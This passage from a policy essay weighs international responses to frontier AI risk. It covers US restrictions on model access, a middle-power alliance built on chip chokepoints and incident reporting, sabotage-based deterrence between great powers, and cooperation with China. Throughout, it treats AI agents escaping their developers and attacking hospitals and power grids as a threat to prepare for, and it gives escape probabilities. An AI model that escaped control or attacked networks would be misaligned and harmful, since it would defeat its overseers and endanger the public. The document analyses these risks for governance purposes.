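None of the four obliges its members to help one another when an AI agent attacks. Many governments would also have little to report. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. At most seven of them (fewer than 30 per cent) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relies on public information, so it may have missed secret arrangements, but a secret reporting system is of little use to companies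 that don't know about it.

### When Washington controls the model

A country inside an American-led coalition can still lose access to the best American models. In June 2026, the United States briefly suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and the government began approving access "customer by customer". The reason was fear of cyberattacks, which had also blocked the deployment of Anthropic's Fable model a few weeks earlier. Hashim thinks the government was right to act but points out that it had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release.

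The restrictions had a good purpose, since a model that finds software flaws is dangerous if attackers get it. But a hospital in Sydney or a grid operator in Hamburg would want the same model to find flaws in its own software before attackers do. A rule based on nationality treats a Chinese hacker and a British hospital's security team alike unless it includes an exception. If officials approve customers one at a time, a foreign hospital may also have to wait behind American companies.

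Something similar happened to Britain after the Second World War. British scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear weapons secrets with other countries, including Britain. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and close cooperation resumed only in 1958. A frontier model is even easier to withhold, because customers of a closed model lose access as soon as the developer cuts them off, whereas the British scientists took home what they had learned.

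Allies could ask for guaranteed access in an emergency, at least for their national cyber agencies. They could also ask to store a copy of the weights in their own countries, though each extra copy would increase the risk of theft. Otherwise they could build their own models, which is slow and expensive, or use Chinese open-weight ones, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in. Nobody could take those away, so if Washington often cuts off its allies, it may push them towards the Chinese models that Congress worries about.

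### An alliance of middle powers

Middle powers are wealthy or technically skilled countries that don't lead in AI, such as Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the larger European states. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together instead of each bargaining alone with a great power. Alex Amadori and colleagues had proposed a more ambitious form of cooperation, focused on AI, in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025). Member countries would restrict dangerous research at home, let others check that they had done so, and use trade measures to press outsiders, eventually including the United States and China, to join.

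An alliance of the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan could slow the construction of new data centres anywhere in the world, because the production of AI chips depends on their companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and its machines depend on German mirrors. Two South Korean companies produce most of the fast memory in AI chips, and Japanese firms supply special chemicals that chip factories need.

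This leverage is hard to use, and so far it has mostly benefited the United States. Asia Times writes that the United States barred ASML from selling these machines to China in 2019. Formally, the Dutch government withheld the licence under American pressure. Using the same leverage against the United States would be much harder, because ASML's machines contain American parts, and South Korea and Japan rely on American troops for their defence. A ban on machines would also take years to have much effect, since existing chips would keep working.

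States can act faster by setting conditions on access to their markets. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models sold there to report serious incidents, wherever the developers are based. A code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gives developers two days to make a first report after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. Under the European rules, it might have argued that the harm was too small to report, but Australia had no comparable rule. An alliance whose members had the same reporting law and immediately shared the reports they received would be a real improvement, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to agree to it.

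Middle powers can do much more to withstand an attack than to prevent one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious escape in a given year is 10 per cent for American laboratories, 10 per cent for Chinese ones and 1 per cent for everyone else's. The chance of at least one escape is then about 19.8 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99). If the middle powers made their own laboratories perfectly safe, that chance would fall only to 19 per cent. If they instead halved the damage an escaped agent could do to their networks, they would halve their expected losses.

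States could prepare for attacks without their main rival by repairing software quickly, keeping backups offline and practising how to run a hospital without its computers. They could also promise to help each other, which the United States and China have not done. The European Union already has a small scheme of this kind. Under its Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in 2025, a member state that suffers a large cyberattack can call on a reserve of specialists from private companies that the Union has hired in advance. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could negotiate a similar arrangement with the Union.

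That would be an alliance in the full sense. Most of these countries are already on friendly terms and have no plans to sabotage one another's power grids, so they could let each other's specialists in. But they would still lack the best models and the logs of the agents most likely to attack them. They could form an alliance against the shared AI threat more easily than other countries, but they have the least power to stop it at its source.

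### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Another proposal relies on fear instead of help. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence. It would start with cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb the rival's data centres. Because every country knows this, none should dare to race. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because neither would survive it. They think the situation already exists and that governments should make it more stable.

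Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and puts a rough probability on each:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 per cent).
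3. If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that deterrence of this kind will slow AI development. The same figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who accepts them should find the proposal alarming, since that outcome could be a war between nuclear powers.

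Many of the objections concern whether China would act. It might trust its nuclear weapons to protect it even from a superintelligent opponent, or expect to catch up by copying. It might also fear retaliation, especially for an attack on American soil. And AI improves gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to strike. Delaney lists a reply to the last objection, that vague threats can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that uncertainty makes it more careful. But uncertainty could also make one side strike over something the other considered routine.

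Sabotage might fail as well. The United States could move its work underground or spread it over many sites. Delaney notes that this would take a lot of time and money, perhaps enough for China to catch up. Even deterrence would require verification, because each side would need a way to check that the other had really slowed down.

A more basic weakness is that the proposal addresses only part of the shared threat. It could slow the projects most likely to lose control of a very capable system, which China would have reason to want, since such a system could overthrow both governments. But it does nothing about a criminal with a downloaded model or an agent that has already escaped. It also gives each country a reason to keep the other's laboratories vulnerable. Delaney suggests that people who favour this kind of deterrence should oppose the highest level of security at data centres, since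 rivals must be able to see in and attack. Terrorists could use the same weaknesses to steal model weights. And if Washington and Beijing expected sabotage from each other, neither would readily believe that an agent in its data centres had got there by accident.

### When the danger comes from outside

Coalition members will often have to deal with an agent or model they didn't build. Their options for dealing with a model depend largely on whether its weights are public. If they are, governments can test the model, as Britain did with Kimi K3, and use the results to decide which defences need work first. They can also forbid their own hospitals and ministries to run it.

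If a closed model was developed outside the coalition, members may know very little about it until it reaches their networks. They can then block the addresses it uses, share samples of its code and shut down any servers it has rented on their territory. A coalition that includes the United States has a great advantage because American companies run most of the world's large cloud services. But like the Counter Ransomware Initiative, it would have no power in a rival's territory, so it couldn't switch off an agent running in a Chinese data centre or read the developer's logs.

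In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg accept this limit and would rather keep China from building powerful AI at all. They argue that Beijing would cheat on any agreement while American courts forced American companies to obey it. They want Washington to deny China chips and know-how, press its allies to do the same, and develop AI as fast as possible. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that their fear of cheating is reasonable. But denying China chips doesn't make American laboratories any safer or affect the Chinese models that people everywhere have already downloaded. Moving faster would probably make escapes from American laboratories more likely.

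### Could the rival join later?

Exclusive groups have sometimes written rules that outsiders later adopted. In 1987, the United States and six allies, including Japan, agreed to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Russia joined this Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995. China applied in 2004 and the members didn't admit it, but by then it had published export rules that largely matched theirs. The United States penalised Chinese companies for missile sales before and after 2004, so publishing the rules did not mean that China always kept to them.

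A coalition can help in the same way on AI if its rules are useful to nonmembers. China could adopt the measurement network's methods without permission. If the Five Eyes agencies agreed on a standard format for reporting an escaped agent, China could use that too, and the members would already have found out which parts of the format fail. If Snidal's reply to Grieco is right, states in a larger group would also worry less about relative gains.

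Pax Silica is different because its purpose would disappear if China joined. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some have called it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, and NE Global reports that critics in China see it as a bloc designed to shut others out. The declaration doesn't forbid its signatories to warn China about an escaped agent, but Chinese officials may well suspect that a safety proposal from the same countries is another way of holding China back. In June, nearly three dozen countries also signed a declaration under the initiative that favours growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That declaration could make governments slower to pass reporting laws, depending on how they interpret it.

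In principle, the United States could join WAICO without defeating its purpose, but it would be entering an organisation that China founded and hosts. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue, two months before the WAICO signing in Shanghai. That timing doesn't support the claim, made by Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times, that the Trump administration called for talks because it saw China gather so many partners. Trump and Xi reached their agreement even though Pax Silica already existed, so rival coalitions and direct talks can coexist.

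Some people from the rival groups already work together. Zeng works at an AI safety institute in Beijing and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge. Contributors to their report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, came from Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent as well as the British Standards Institution and European universities. The report recommends joint incident reporting and emergency exercises across borders. It doesn't cover military AI or represent any government's position, which probably made it easier to write. But a middle-power alliance that wanted to let China join later could start by inviting these people to watch its exercises and publishing its reporting format in Chinese.
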